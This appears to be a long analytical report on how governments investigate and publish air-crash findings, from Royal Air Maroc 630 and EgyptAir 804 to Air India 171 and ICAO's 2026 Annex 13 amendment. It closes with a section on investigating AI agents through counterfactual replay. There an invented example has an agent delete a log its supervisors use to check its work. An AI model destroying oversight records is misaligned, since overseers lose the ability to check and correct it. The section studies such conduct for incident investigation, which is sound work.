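Some governments may avoid a finding of suicide because suicide brings shame on a family or because their country's main religion forbids it. The crash of Royal Air Maroc Flight 630 is a useful test of this explanation. On 21 August 1994, the ATR 42 turboprop dived into the Atlas Mountains ten minutes after leaving Agadir for Casablanca, killing all 44 people aboard. Three days later, the Moroccan commission of inquiry announced that the captain had disconnected the autopilot and flown the aircraft at the ground. It attributed the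 crash to "the deliberate will of the pilot who wished to end his life", as Deseret News' *Plane crash filled pilot's death wish* reported.

Morocco made its finding public even though it is a Muslim country and the crash involved its national airline, so religion and concern for a national carrier don't always keep a government silent. The evidence may have left it little choice, because the co-pilot had called for help and begun to say something about the captain before the recording ended. According to The Moscow Times' *Suicidal Pilot Responsible for Deadly Plane Crash*, French officials in Paris, where a laboratory had read the recorders, said the data supported the finding.

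The commission announced its conclusion quickly, but it was still looking for a motive. The Moroccan pilots' union objected that the captain had been in full control of himself before departure and had shown no sign of unhappiness. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Extrémní případy psychického selhání leteckého personálu* (2019), a study of psychological failures among aircrew, gave relationship problems as the motive but noted the union's doubts. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident ATR 42-312 CN-CDT, Sunday 21 August 1994* relies only on news and other unofficial sources. If the commission wrote a full report, it is hard to find, and outsiders have had little means of checking either the commission's finding or the union's objection.

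### Public order

Concern for public order is the best-supported explanation for the silence. The CAAC reportedly gave this reason, and it fits the government's other behaviour. The New York Times reported that Chinese leaders treat major disasters as possible threats to social stability. Officials censored reports and discussion in the days after the crash, and when the American documents reached Chinese websites in 2026, censors began deleting posts about them within about a day.

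That does not make it a good reason. Silence has not prevented speculation. A theory that one of the pilots had committed murder-suicide spread in China soon after the crash, and the CAAC denied it without offering another explanation. Accounts of the 2026 release describe deleted posts but no disorder, although the deletions make this a poor test of what open publication would do. It is also hard to see how information about a civil airliner's fuel switches could affect national security.

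### Fear of imitation

Publicity about one suicide can lead to others, so a government might reasonably worry that a detailed report would encourage another pilot. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* (Laukkala, Vuorio and colleagues, 2018) looked for this effect in American accident records. Pilots' suicides accounted for 6 of 1,292 fatal accidents in the five years before the Germanwings crash and 3 of 454 in the two years after it. The share was 1.4 times as high afterwards, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 4.2, so the data are consistent with a large fall, no change or a fourfold rise. German records contained no such suicides in either period.

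There is better evidence that pilot suicides by aircraft rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* found that the risk of such suicides in American private and other non-airline flying was 3.68 times higher in the year after the attacks. One young pilot deliberately flew into a tall office building. But the attacks also caused widespread distress, which may account for part of the increase, and they received far more attention than any accident report. In *Self-Crash Murder–Suicide*, the psychiatrist Soubrier asks whether the Germanwings co-pilot was imitating earlier crashes, including the Moroccan one, but has no direct evidence of this.

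The risk of imitation is a good reason to leave dramatic detail out of a report, as the World Health Organization advises for news about suicide, but it does little to justify publishing nothing, especially when newspapers around the world have already reported the suspicion.

### Respect for the dead and real doubt

A wrong finding can harm a dead pilot's reputation and family, which is a reason to be careful with names and cockpit recordings. Annex 13 already protects both. The CAAC's silence has protected the China Eastern crew badly, because all three pilots remain under suspicion while it withholds what it knows. At least two of them may have been victims, and one of those two may have died trying to save the aircraft.

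Real doubt about the cause is a more respectable reason to hesitate. The suicide researcher Lester (2019) argues that none of the suspected airline cases he reviewed had a thorough psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's mental state from medical records and interviews. Without one, he says, suicide remains a hypothesis, though the most likely one. *Commercial Aircraft-Assisted Suicide Accident Investigations Re-Visited* (2023) compares the reports on SilkAir 185, EgyptAir 990, LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525, and finds full medical and psychosocial histories only in the Germanwings report.

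Uncertainty about motive, or even about who moved the switches, would not prevent Chinese investigators from publishing what the data recorder captured. Malaysia's investigators had much less evidence and still explained what they did and did not know. Late reports are also common for other reasons, so a missing report is not in itself evidence that a government is hiding a suicide. Fliegerfaust cites an IATA finding that states had completed only 63% of reports in line with their obligations for accidents investigated between 2019 and 2023.

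### The best defence of silence, and its cost

A Chinese official could defend the silence as follows. The investigators know roughly what happened but may not be able to prove who did it. Regulators learned about pilot suicide from Germanwings, and one more case would teach them little. *No Clear Pattern* (Werfelman, 2016) reports that research has not found a way to predict such acts. Publication would therefore do little for safety, and it could cause great harm by accusing the wrong person or prompting an imitator.

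The weak point in this defence is the claim that there is little left to learn. After Germanwings, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times. Flight 5735 had three and still crashed. The voice recording could show whether the other pilots had any warning, how long they had to react, whether they tried to restore the fuel supply, and whether anyone could have overpowered the person responsible. If the struggle Guzzetti describes took place, regulators need to know why it failed before they rely on a second person as a safeguard.

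Medical evidence can also be useful even if it does not predict the next case. After a captain tried to crash a Japan Airlines flight in 1982, Japanese investigators partly blamed the airline's medical examinations and a company doctor who had wrongly let him return to work, according to *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety*. An airline can correct such failures without identifying every dangerous pilot. Only Chinese investigators can find out whether China Eastern had similar failures.

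The NTSB cannot fill the gap either. According to ICAO's *United States SIP practices*, American law lets it use information from a foreign investigation in its own safety recommendations at any time, even during the two years of secrecy. But recommendations about the crew would need the audio and medical records, which China holds. Regulators elsewhere have also lacked an official account of Flight 5735 to compare with the 2025 loss of Air India 171, in which both fuel switches also moved to cutoff.

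The CAAC could meet most of the serious objections to publishing with a limited report. It could describe the switch movements, the dive and any attempts by the crew to recover, and state how sure it is that somebody acted deliberately. If it cannot identify that person, it could explain why. It would not need to release the recording, publish anyone's name or guess at a motive.

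## Investigations stopped, aircraft shot down, and the 2026 change to Annex 13

China has never announced an end to its investigation of Flight 5735. Other governments have stopped a safety investigation because they suspected a crime, as Egypt did with EgyptAir 804. Some have investigated crashes that their own forces caused, as with three airliners hit by air defence fire. ICAO adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13 on 27 March 2026 to deal with both problems.

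### EgyptAir 804

On 19 May 2016 an EgyptAir Airbus A320 flying from Paris to Cairo disappeared over the Mediterranean, killing all 66 people on board. It crashed in international waters, so Egypt led the safety investigation as the State of Registry, according to the BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320 registered SU-GCC operated by Egyptair*. France took part as the State of Design.

In December 2016 the Egyptian investigators reported traces of explosive on human remains. According to UPI (2018), they treated the crash as a malicious act and passed the investigation to the judicial authorities. In July 2018 the BEA publicly disagreed. It thought a fire had most likely broken out in the cockpit and spread rapidly, and it noted that Egypt had not published a final report that might explain why the two agencies differed.

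That report, the Egyptian Aircraft Accident Investigation Directorate's *EgyptAir A320 Aircraft crash in the Mediterranean* (2024), appeared on 29 October 2024, more than eight years after the crash. Its chronology of exchanges with other investigators has no entry between June 2017, when the BEA sent a contribution, and October 2023, when the BEA sent a study of oxygen-fed fires. The directorate finished about a year after the work resumed.

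The directorate concluded that explosive materials in the forward galley, just behind the cockpit, had started the fire. It said the resulting pressure damaged the co-pilot's oxygen supply, and the escaping oxygen made the fire worse. A committee set up by the judicial authorities had reported that somebody had hidden an explosive device in the catering trolleys.

Much of the dispute concerns the order of events. The co-pilot called out "fire", a lavatory smoke warning followed 44 seconds later, and an electronics compartment warning came 46 seconds after that. The directorate argued that a cockpit fire would have triggered the electronics warning first, because the two areas have separate ventilation. The BEA replied that a cockpit fire could also have produced this sequence. The co-pilot's call slightly supports the BEA's position because he was in the cockpit and reported the fire first,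 although he was also close to the galley.

The two agencies also disagreed about the wreckage. Heat had affected twelve of the recovered pieces. The BEA said four of them, all missing from the draft report's list, came from the cockpit, while the directorate said only one did. One of the four is the top of a passenger door, so the directorate was right about at least that piece. But heat damage is poor evidence of a bomb, because both sides agree there was a fire.

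Evidence of an explosion is weaker. The BEA, which has recordings of real explosions in flight and on the ground, said that the cockpit microphone would normally pick up a blast in the galley, and complained that the directorate had not identified any such sound. The directorate replied, citing an ICAO manual, that cockpit recordings have rarely given clues to a detonation. It also relied on sudden spikes in the recorded acceleration, which the BEA attributed to fire damage in the wiring. Even if the spikes were genuine, they came more than four minutes after the co-pilot's call, so they could not show that an explosion started the fire.

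The French account has gaps too. The directorate objected that the BEA's study assumed a fire in the co-pilot's oxygen mask box without identifying what ignited it, or whether the fire or the oxygen leak came first. A cockpit fire also doesn't explain the traces of explosive, but similar traces on TWA 800, found without blast damage, proved misleading. On the published evidence, a cockpit fire seems more likely than a bomb, though neither side has established how the fire began. *Inquest into the death of Richard Osman in EgyptAir flight MSR804 concludes*, an article by the law firm Stewarts, reports that the expert at the inquest into one passenger's death also rejected an explosive device as the cause.

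Both countries had an interest in the outcome. A bomb on a flight from Paris might reflect badly on French airport security. A cockpit fire might point to the airline's maintenance, since an engineer had replaced the co-pilot's oxygen box, or to the design of the French-made aircraft. Under the consultation procedure, the directorate appended the BEA's comments and oxygen study to the report, so readers could at least compare the two arguments.

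The delay was more harmful than the disagreement, because other airlines had to wait eight years for an official report. They needed to know about a fire risk beside the pilots' seats if the BEA was right, or to look at how caterers screen their trolleys if Egypt was right.

### Why a state's own involvement is a problem

Annex 13's rule that investigators must be independent works reasonably well when the country's aviation regulator has approved a bad design. It helps less when the country's army may have fired the missile, because the investigators, the soldiers and often the prosecutors all answer to the same government.

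In a 2022 paper for the ICAO Assembly, Canada and several dozen other states argued that such a government automatically has a conflict of interest. Whatever it does may look like an attempt to minimise its responsibility or blame somebody else. It also has an incentive to delay, mishandle evidence or overrule its investigators. Even if it follows every rule, other countries may distrust and ignore its safety recommendations. The paper names no crash, but Canada had lost many citizens and residents two years earlier on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752.

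### MH17: Ukraine delegates the investigation

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, about two-thirds of them Dutch. Ukraine was the State of Occurrence, but it was fighting Russian-backed separatists in the area, and its own forces had missiles of the type involved. Ukraine delegated the safety investigation to the Netherlands within a week.

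In its final report on Flight MH17, published in October 2015, the Dutch Safety Board identified the warhead and the weapon, a Buk surface-to-air missile system. It calculated that the missile had come from within an area of about 320 square kilometres, but did not identify who had fired it. That was a matter for the Joint Investigation Team, a criminal inquiry by police and prosecutors from five countries, which traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder.

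The Dutch investigators divided the work much as the AAIB had at Lockerbie, but this time the safety investigation also criticised a government. Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting only up to 32,000 feet, and MH17 was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close all of it. The Board's willingness to criticise Ukraine, the state that had appointed it, is good evidence of its independence.

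Delegating the investigation did not remove every national interest from it. The Netherlands had lost more citizens than any other country, and Ukraine was a member of the criminal investigation team. Russia rejected the findings of both inquiries. But the Netherlands was not a suspect, and it could publish its technical reasoning without first deciding which side to accuse.

### Flight 752: Iran investigates its own armed forces

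Iran's air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile was responsible. As the State of Occurrence, Iran kept control of the safety investigation, and its investigators belonged to the country's civil aviation authority. The BEA's laboratory did not receive the flight recorders for readout until July.

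The final report, published in March 2021, accepted that an air defence unit had mistaken the aircraft for a hostile target and launched two missiles at it. According to the Iranian account, the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so the operator misjudged the direction the aircraft was coming from. He failed to reach his commanders and fired without permission.

Iran's investigators therefore conceded the most damaging fact, but they depended on the armed forces for information about everything that happened inside the air defence system. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the report did not explain the underlying reasons for the launch, or why Iran had left its airspace open to airliners while it expected an attack. The second question is more useful for preventing another such loss, and also more embarrassing to senior officials.

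Even by Iran's account, the operator fired on purpose, though he misidentified the target. In the terms used for pilots, the action is established, but whether he meant to kill civilians depends on what he believed he was shooting at. A foreign investigator could not judge that without the unit's radar data, its radio traffic and access to the operator.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: the evidence is in another country

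On 25 December 2024, Russian air defence fire damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 as it approached Grozny. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed near Aktau, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Kazakhstan became the State of Occurrence because the aircraft crashed there, although the damage had occurred in Russia.

Kazakhstan was not a suspect, which made it a better lead investigator than Russia would have been, but the choice of investigator was still disputed. President Aliyev of Azerbaijan said his country had refused a proposal to involve the Interstate Aviation Committee, a regional body based in Moscow, because Russian officials dominated it. Delegating an investigation does little to make it independent if the new body is close to the suspect.

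In October 2025 President Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft. In April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries issued a statement settling the matter, with compensation, as Петрова (2026) reported in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*. The statement attributed the crash to an unintentional action by Russia's air defence system, according to Daryo's news summary, *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released*. In July 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the two countries had settled every question about the crash, as Радио Азаттык, Radio Free Europe's Kazakh service, reported in *Лавров*.

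The settlement may satisfy Russia and Azerbaijan, but other airlines still need a safety report that explains why Grozny was still open to airliners, what warnings the crew received, and how a badly damaged aircraft stayed in the air long enough for 29 people to survive. Annex 13 requires Kazakhstan to report on the crash whether or not Russia and Azerbaijan still disagree.

### What Amendment 20 says

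ICAO's panel of accident investigators drafted the three main changes at two successive meetings. *Amendment to Annex 13 update* (Chakib, 2024), a slide presentation by an officer in ICAO's Middle East office, traces each change to its origin. Each change's legal force depends on where ICAO put it.

| Change | Place in Annex 13 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The State of Occurrence remains responsible for investigating, even after unlawful interference | A note below 5.11 | Clarifies an existing duty |
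| Investigators' access no longer covers only "available" evidence | The Standard in 5.4.3 | Binding, unless a state notifies a difference |
| States with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation or invite observers | Attachment G, with a note to 3.2 pointing to it | Voluntary guidance |

According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), written two months before ICAO adopted the amendment, the note clarifies that states must complete a safety investigation even after unlawful interference. Notes in an ICAO annex are not part of the Standards, so the duty to complete an investigation has to come from the existing rules. The note mainly makes it harder for governments to justify reading those rules differently.

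ICAO added the word "available" in the first amendment after access to evidence became a Standard. *Proposed Amendment to Annex 13* (Chakib, 2024) explains the objection that authorities could misread the word as permission to withhold sensitive material. For example, an air force might say that its radar recordings exist but are not "available" to civilians. Removing the word rules out that argument, but it gives investigators no way to discover a recording that the air force keeps secret.

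The Commission says that ICAO "encouraged" states with conflicts of interest to delegate investigations voluntarily. States could already delegate, as Ukraine did in 2014, so the attachment adds advice about when to do so. A state that keeps the investigation can invite ICAO or other countries to observe. The guidance also suggests giving the public verified facts promptly and keeping victims' families informed.

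Some descriptions make the package sound stronger than it is. ICAO's announcement said "new global standards" would ensure that conflicts of interest do not halt or compromise investigations. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/714* (2026) says the amendment will be binding under international law, which is true of the change to 5.4.3 but not of the advice on delegation. The lawyers Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026), in *Silence as Risk*, call delegation a "legitimate and necessary tool", although no government has to use it. They acknowledge that the amendment introduces no sanctions.

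There are practical reasons to leave delegation voluntary. Under the Chicago Convention each state is sovereign over its own territory, and Canada accepted in its paper that the state where the crash happened must decide how to deal with its conflict of interest. Under a compulsory rule, someone would also have to decide whether a government was a suspect, often within days of the crash and before anyone had examined the wreckage. At that stage, Iran was still denying that it had fired a missile. Many states would probably have refused such a rule or notified a difference.

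The guidance on observers may therefore be more realistic than the guidance on handing over investigations. A government that would never hand over an investigation might accept two foreign investigators in the room when technicians read the recorders. The observers could not force the government to answer questions, but they could tell other countries if evidence disappeared.

### Which cases it would have changed

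The amendment becomes applicable on 23 November 2028, so it has not yet applied to any case. EgyptAir 804 is the case it would most probably have changed. Egypt treated a suspected crime as a reason to pass the investigation to the judicial authorities, and the note addresses that step. The BEA could have cited the note in 2018, when it was asking for a final report. An earlier report would not necessarily have been better, since the two agencies still disagreed after eight years, but other investigators could have begun testing both explanations much sooner.

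The 2026 change to Annex 13 would not have changed the MH17 investigation. Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands without being told to, and the Dutch investigators' main difficulty was reaching wreckage in a war zone, which new wording in Annex 13 cannot solve.

The note would have been irrelevant to Flight 752, because Iran finished its investigation and published a report. The attachment describes Iran's position almost perfectly, but Iran could have declined the advice. The stricter rule on access would have given Iran's civilian investigators a better legal argument for obtaining military records, though it is doubtful that they could have used it against their own country's armed forces.

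The new guidance only partly covers Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, because it addresses cases where the State of Occurrence is linked to the act. Kazakhstan, the State of Occurrence, had no such link, and much of the evidence about the missiles was in Russia. Annex 13 already requires any state to give the lead investigator relevant information on request, but the rule is still limited to information "available to it". The note on completing investigations is more useful in this case, because it makes it harder to treat a diplomatic settlement as the end of the matter.

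The amendment is weakest where a government does not publish its findings, as with China Eastern 5735, because publication was already mandatory. The CAAC has not claimed that a criminal inquiry replaced its own investigation, so a note that investigations should continue would not require anything new of it.

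## Air India 171: an investigation conducted amid public accusation

On 12 June 2025 Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London Gatwick, lost power in both engines seconds after takeoff from Ahmedabad and crashed into a medical college hostel. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Both fuel switches had moved to cutoff, as on China Eastern 5735. China's investigators did not publish this about their crash, but India's did within a month of theirs, along with a brief paraphrase of what the pilots said about the switches. Much of the public argument has been about how to interpret that paraphrase.

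As of 5 December 2026, India had not released a final report. On 18 November the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the inquiry was at its "fag end" and asked for two to three more weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The judges agreed to take up the case again after two weeks, Roy reports in *Air India crash probe nearing completion*.

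### The preliminary report

India led the safety investigation as the State of Occurrence. Its Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau ("the Bureau" here, because it shares its initials with the British AAIB) published a preliminary report on 12 July 2025, thirty days after the crash. FinTech BizNews' *Fuel Supply To Engines Was Cut Off* (2025) reproduces most of it. The NTSB took part, with advisers from Boeing, the engine maker GE and the FAA.

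The aircraft had two recorders, each storing both flight data and cockpit sound. Fire and impact badly damaged the rear one, but the forward one had its own back-up power supply and captured the whole flight.

| Seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The aircraft reaches 180 knots; immediately afterwards one fuel switch goes from run to cutoff, and the other follows about a second later |
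| 8 | Both engines have slowed below idle, and an emergency turbine is supplying hydraulic power |
| 13 | The switch for engine 1 returns to run |
| 17 | The switch for engine 2 returns to run |
| 26 | A pilot transmits a mayday call |
| 32 | The recording ends |

Both engines relit. Engine 1 had begun to recover, but engine 2 was still losing speed when the aircraft hit the hostel.

Investigators found both fuel switches in the "run" position in the wreckage, which agrees with the flight recorder data. They found the thrust levers near idle, but the data show they stayed at take-off power until the impact. The position of a control in burnt wreckage is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of its position before the impact.

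The Bureau wrote that one pilot "is heard asking the other why did he cutoff" and that the other replied that he had not. It did not identify the speakers, quote their exact words or give the time of the exchange. The first officer was flying the aircraft and the captain was monitoring. The Bureau recommended no action to operators or manufacturers of the aircraft or its engines.

### How the switches lock

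The two fuel switches sit just below the thrust levers. Moving one to cutoff stops the fuel to that engine. Pilots normally use them on the ground, to start and shut down the engines, and touch them in flight only for events such as an engine fire or a restart. A spring-loaded lock holds each switch in place until the pilot pulls the switch outwards. Brackets on either side protect the pair from knocks.

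In December 2018 the FAA published an advisory bulletin because Boeing 737 operators had found fuel switches installed with the lock disengaged. Such a switch can move without being pulled first, so a stray hand or a falling object might move it. The FAA did not consider this an unsafe condition and only suggested inspections. The 787's switch has a similar lock. Air India told the Bureau that it had not carried out the inspections because they were not mandatory, according to the passage quoted by The Tribune. The airline had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023, for reasons unrelated to the switches, and nobody had reported a switch defect on the aircraft since.

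On 29 July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). The manufacturer was still examining the complete module in Seattle. Mehta's *Air India AI-171 Crash* qualified the finding, reporting that checks had found nothing "so far".

A sound lock makes it very unlikely that the switches were knocked accidentally. That explanation was already weak, because something would have had to knock two guarded switches a second apart. The strength of the result also depends on how well the mechanism survived, since the fire badly damaged the unit around the thrust levers. The result has little bearing on the two main rival theories, an electrical fault and a pilot moving the switches. The electrical contacts behind a switch can be faulty even if its lock works, and a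 pilot can still pull the switch out of the lock, on purpose or by mistake.

### Fault, mistake or deliberate act

The case for an electrical fault begins with the recorder, which logs only an electrical signal that normally corresponds to the switch's position. If a fault produced the cutoff signal, the engines could lose fuel while both switches stayed at run. One pilot might then assume that the other had shut the engines down, and the other would truthfully deny it. The later return to run would also fit, because a pilot trying to restart an engine moves its switch to cutoff and back.

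Supporters of this theory can also point to the emergency turbine, a small propeller that drops out of the fuselage when the aircraft loses power. The Bureau said airport cameras filmed it extending "during the initial climb immediately after lift-off", but gave no clock time. If the turbine began to extend before the switches moved, something else must have failed first. The previous crew also reported a fault message about a stabiliser position sensor that morning, though engineers had dealt with it and released the aircraft.

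But the fault would have had to affect both engines about a second apart, although designers keep the two engines' controls separate to prevent one fault from stopping both. It would then have had to clear on each engine in turn when a pilot moved its switch. Nothing published connects a sensor in the tail with the fuel supply. The turbine's first recorded output came about five seconds after the cutoff, as one would expect if the cutoff had triggered the turbine. The Bureau should publish the timing of the camera frames, which could settle this point.

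*Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots, which disputes the accusations against the crew, wants the Bureau to consider an American firm's findings. The government told the court in July that investigators had completed four simulation tests that one of the petitioners had requested. Such tests can show whether a known failure would produce the recorded sequence, but they are less useful for an unknown failure because a simulator reproduces only the faults programmed into it.

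A pilot might instead have moved the switches by mistake. Pilots shut down both engines with the same two movements after every flight, and people sometimes carry out a practised routine at the wrong moment. Someone who made such a slip could honestly deny it. The monitoring pilot would normally raise the landing gear a few seconds after take-off, and investigators found the gear lever still down, which would fit a pilot moving the switches instead. But the lever may have stayed down because the engines failed first. It is also in a different place and moves differently, so confusing it with two locked switches would be a very unusual error.

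The argument for a deliberate act is that each switch needs two movements, the one-second gap is consistent with a hand moving from one switch to the next, and the engines responded normally once the switches were returned to run. If one pilot cut off the fuel on purpose, the other presumably tried to restore it. Either the pilot who denied cutting off the fuel was lying, or the pilot who asked about it had done it himself.

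On the published evidence, a person probably moved the fuel switches, but it is much less clear that he meant to crash. On China Eastern 5735, somebody also pushed the nose down after cutting off the fuel. The Bureau has reported no such action on Flight 171, which hit the first building with its wings level and its nose slightly up. The Bureau has also published nothing about motive, and its paraphrase of the cockpit conversation does not show which pilot acted.

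### How a paraphrase became an accusation

The Bureau wrote that the switches "transitioned" to cutoff, a verb that does not indicate whether anyone moved them. OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off* (2025) used the plainer "set to" cutoff, which suggests that someone did, though it added that the reason was unclear. Maktoob Media's *Engine fuel switches were cut off before Air India crash* (2025) departed further from the original wording by putting the Bureau's paraphrase of the pilots' conversation in quotation marks, as "Why did you cut off?" and "I didn't." The pilots may have said something close to this, but the Bureau had not published their exact words.

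Other outlets were careful. Fortune (2025) reported that the Bureau had offered no conclusions and apportioned no blame, and India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) made the same point in August. However, withholding the speakers' identities gave the pilots little protection because there were only two of them. Readers could reason that the first officer, who was flying, was occupied with the controls, so the captain must have moved the switches. Many people treated this reasonable guess as established fact.

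Unnamed sources then gave the press an explanation that the Bureau had not. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that American government and industry officials thought the evidence suggested the captain had deliberately crashed the aircraft, and that this view had caused tension with the Indian investigators. In January 2026 Bloomberg News, citing sources close to the investigation, reported that investigators were leaning towards a deliberate act by one of the pilots and had ruled out mechanical failure.

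These sources may have known much more than the public, and the leak after the Germanwings crash turned out to be accurate. But FBI insiders were also confident that a bomb had brought down TWA 800. Outsiders cannot check an anonymous summary of a recording they have not heard. American officials also come from the country that built the aircraft, and Annex 13 bars participating states from disclosing findings without India's consent. The claim that investigators had ruled out a mechanical failure is hard to reconcile with the examination of the module in Seattle, which was still under way six months later.

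On the first anniversary of the crash, the Bureau responded that its preliminary report was never meant to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). It promised conclusions based on "verified evidence and sound scientific analysis", quoted in Prokerala's *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026). Gajara's *AI-171 Crash* reports that a pilots' body, distrustful of partial disclosure, had already opposed any interim report, warning that it would cause confusion.

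The criticism may also have slowed the investigation. An unnamed source quoted in *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready* (Lalitha, 2026) blamed the delay on the reaction to the preliminary report. Gajara gives more ordinary reasons, including unfinished engine analysis and data recovery.

### The petition by the captain's father

The captain's 91-year-old father and the pilots' federation asked the Supreme Court for an independent inquiry led by one of its retired judges. A safety organisation and a law student filed separate petitions. The petitioners object that the Bureau concentrated on the pilots without conclusive evidence. According to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), they also argue that an inquiry that fails to identify the exact cause would endanger future passengers.

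The families have a serious point about independence. The Bureau belongs to the civil aviation ministry, which also oversees the aviation regulator, and three of the regulator's officers helped at the crash site. A thorough investigation might have to examine why nobody in India made the 2018 inspections compulsory. Blaming a dead pilot would be more convenient for the ministry than explaining that. This is why the families want somebody else to check the Bureau's work, though it does not show that the Bureau is biased.

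According to Yadav, in *Air India crash report likely in Oct*, the Bureau replied that Indian law and the Chicago Convention give it exclusive responsibility and form a "complete code", leaving no basis for a parallel inquiry. It added that other countries already take part through their accredited representatives. The Bureau's position also has practical support, because a second inquiry would need the same burnt module and recording, and a judge is no better placed than an engineer to decide whether a circuit failed. After Air India 182, the judge leading India's inquiry correctly attributed the loss to a bomb, and did so more firmly than the Canadian board, but a judge's confidence cannot replace missing technical evidence.

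Inviting observers from a country with no connection to the aircraft or the airline would address much of the concern about independence without restarting the investigation. ICAO's new guidance suggests that states with a conflict of interest invite observers, although ICAO wrote it for cases where the state itself may have been involved in the act.

At an earlier hearing, the court told the captain's father that his son was not to blame and that he should not carry that burden. The remark was humane, and no official finding blames the captain. But the judges had no more basis for clearing him than the unnamed officials had for publicly accusing him. Taken literally, the remark also rules out an honest mistake, which the published evidence leaves possible.

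In July 2026 the court decided to wait for the final report before considering anything further (Mohanty, 2026, *Final Ahmedabad crash probe report to be submitted in October*). The federation could meanwhile send its material to the Bureau. The government promised to file the draft in a sealed cover in the first week of October (The Pioneer, 2026, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*). In November a lawyer for one of the petitioners opposed further delay, noting that the Bureau had expected to finish its draft by early October and that the final report was still unpublished.

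### Whether to publish the full transcript or none of it

The Bureau could have left the conversation out of its preliminary report. None of its recommendations depended on the exchange, whereas every airline flying the 787 had reason to want the switch data. But leaving it out would have removed the one published fact in favour of at least one of the pilots, when the switch data already pointed towards them. Somebody might also have leaked the conversation, and the first public version would then have come from a person with no duty to be accurate.

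A full transcript would have prevented the invented dialogue and shown how long after the cutoff the question came. A pilot who asked within a second had probably seen a hand or a switch move, while one who asked five seconds later could have been reacting to the failing engines. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice and many of the small cockpit sounds that may help explain what happened, and after a month the Bureau had completed only an initial analysis of the audio. Publication would also have revealed which pilot was asked the question, and many readers would have taken the question as proof of his guilt and disbelieved his denial. If later analysis had found a fault, the Bureau could not have undone the damage to him or his family.

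The Bureau would have done better to publish none of the conversation in July 2025. People could use the paraphrase to accuse somebody, but it had too little detail for them to test the accusation. The Bureau could have published the switch data and said plainly that it was still analysing the voice recording and had not yet excluded a fault, a mistake or a deliberate act. That would not have stopped the speculation, but people would have had less information to base it on.

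If the Bureau concludes that a pilot moved the switches, its final report should print the exact words spoken around the cutoff, with the speakers' roles and the timing, because readers could not otherwise judge the finding. Annex 13 allows a final report to use protected records where they are relevant to the analysis. The "absolute" Indian prohibition that the Bureau cited in court covers audio and images. The Bureau regards transcripts as confidential too, but it has already published a paraphrase of the most sensitive exchange.

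## AI incidents: finding out whether a model acted toward a goal

When an AI model has done something harmful, investigators can restart it from a saved point in its work, hundreds of times if necessary, with one fact changed, and see whether it does the same thing again. India's investigators cannot rerun Flight 171 with the same pilots and one thing changed to see whether the fuel switches still move. Rerunning a model helps a great deal in finding out why it acted, although the evidence has weaknesses that evidence from an aircraft's recorders does not.

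The systems in question are agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent writes out some reasoning, sends a command to a computer, reads the result and continues, often for hours. Its log normally holds every command, so the question of action is easier to answer than it was for SilkAir 185, at least when only one agent was at work. Deliberateness is harder to establish, because the agent may have done the harmful thing to bring about some result, by mistake, or as a side effect of something else. If it was pursuing a result, the question of motive is why. The user may have asked for that result, training may have made the agent persist with tasks almost regardless of the consequences, or the agent may have had a goal that nobody gave it.

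### A definition of intention that investigators can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward and colleagues, defines intention without first settling whether a machine has a mind. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a man drives to the shop for milk and wakes his neighbour by starting the car. He would have stayed at home if there had already been milk in the fridge, so he intended to get milk. Waking the neighbour was a side effect, because he would have driven even if the neighbour had already been awake.

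More formally, let π be the way of acting that the system chose, O an outcome of it, and π′ some alternative. The system intended O if, for at least one alternative,

value of π ≤ value of π′ when O is guaranteed.

The behaviour π was worth choosing only because it brought about the outcome O. Investigators cannot directly observe what a language model values, so they use counterfactual replay, in which they guarantee that O will happen, rerun the model repeatedly and count how often its behaviour changes.

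The numbers in this example are invented. An agent working on a company's accounts deletes a log that its supervisors use to check its work. It may have done this to free disk space to finish the job, or to hide what it had done. Investigators restart the agent from just before the deletion, 200 times under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent deletes the log |
|---|---|
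| Nothing changed | 160 (80%) |
| The disk already has plenty of free space | 12 (6%) |
| The supervisors already cannot read the log | 156 (78%) |

With 200 runs each, chance could easily produce a gap of two percentage points, but not one of 74. The agent was trying to free space, and there is no sign in these replays that it was also trying to conceal anything. The supervisors still lost their log, and an agent that destroys records whenever it runs short of space is dangerous even if it intends no harm.

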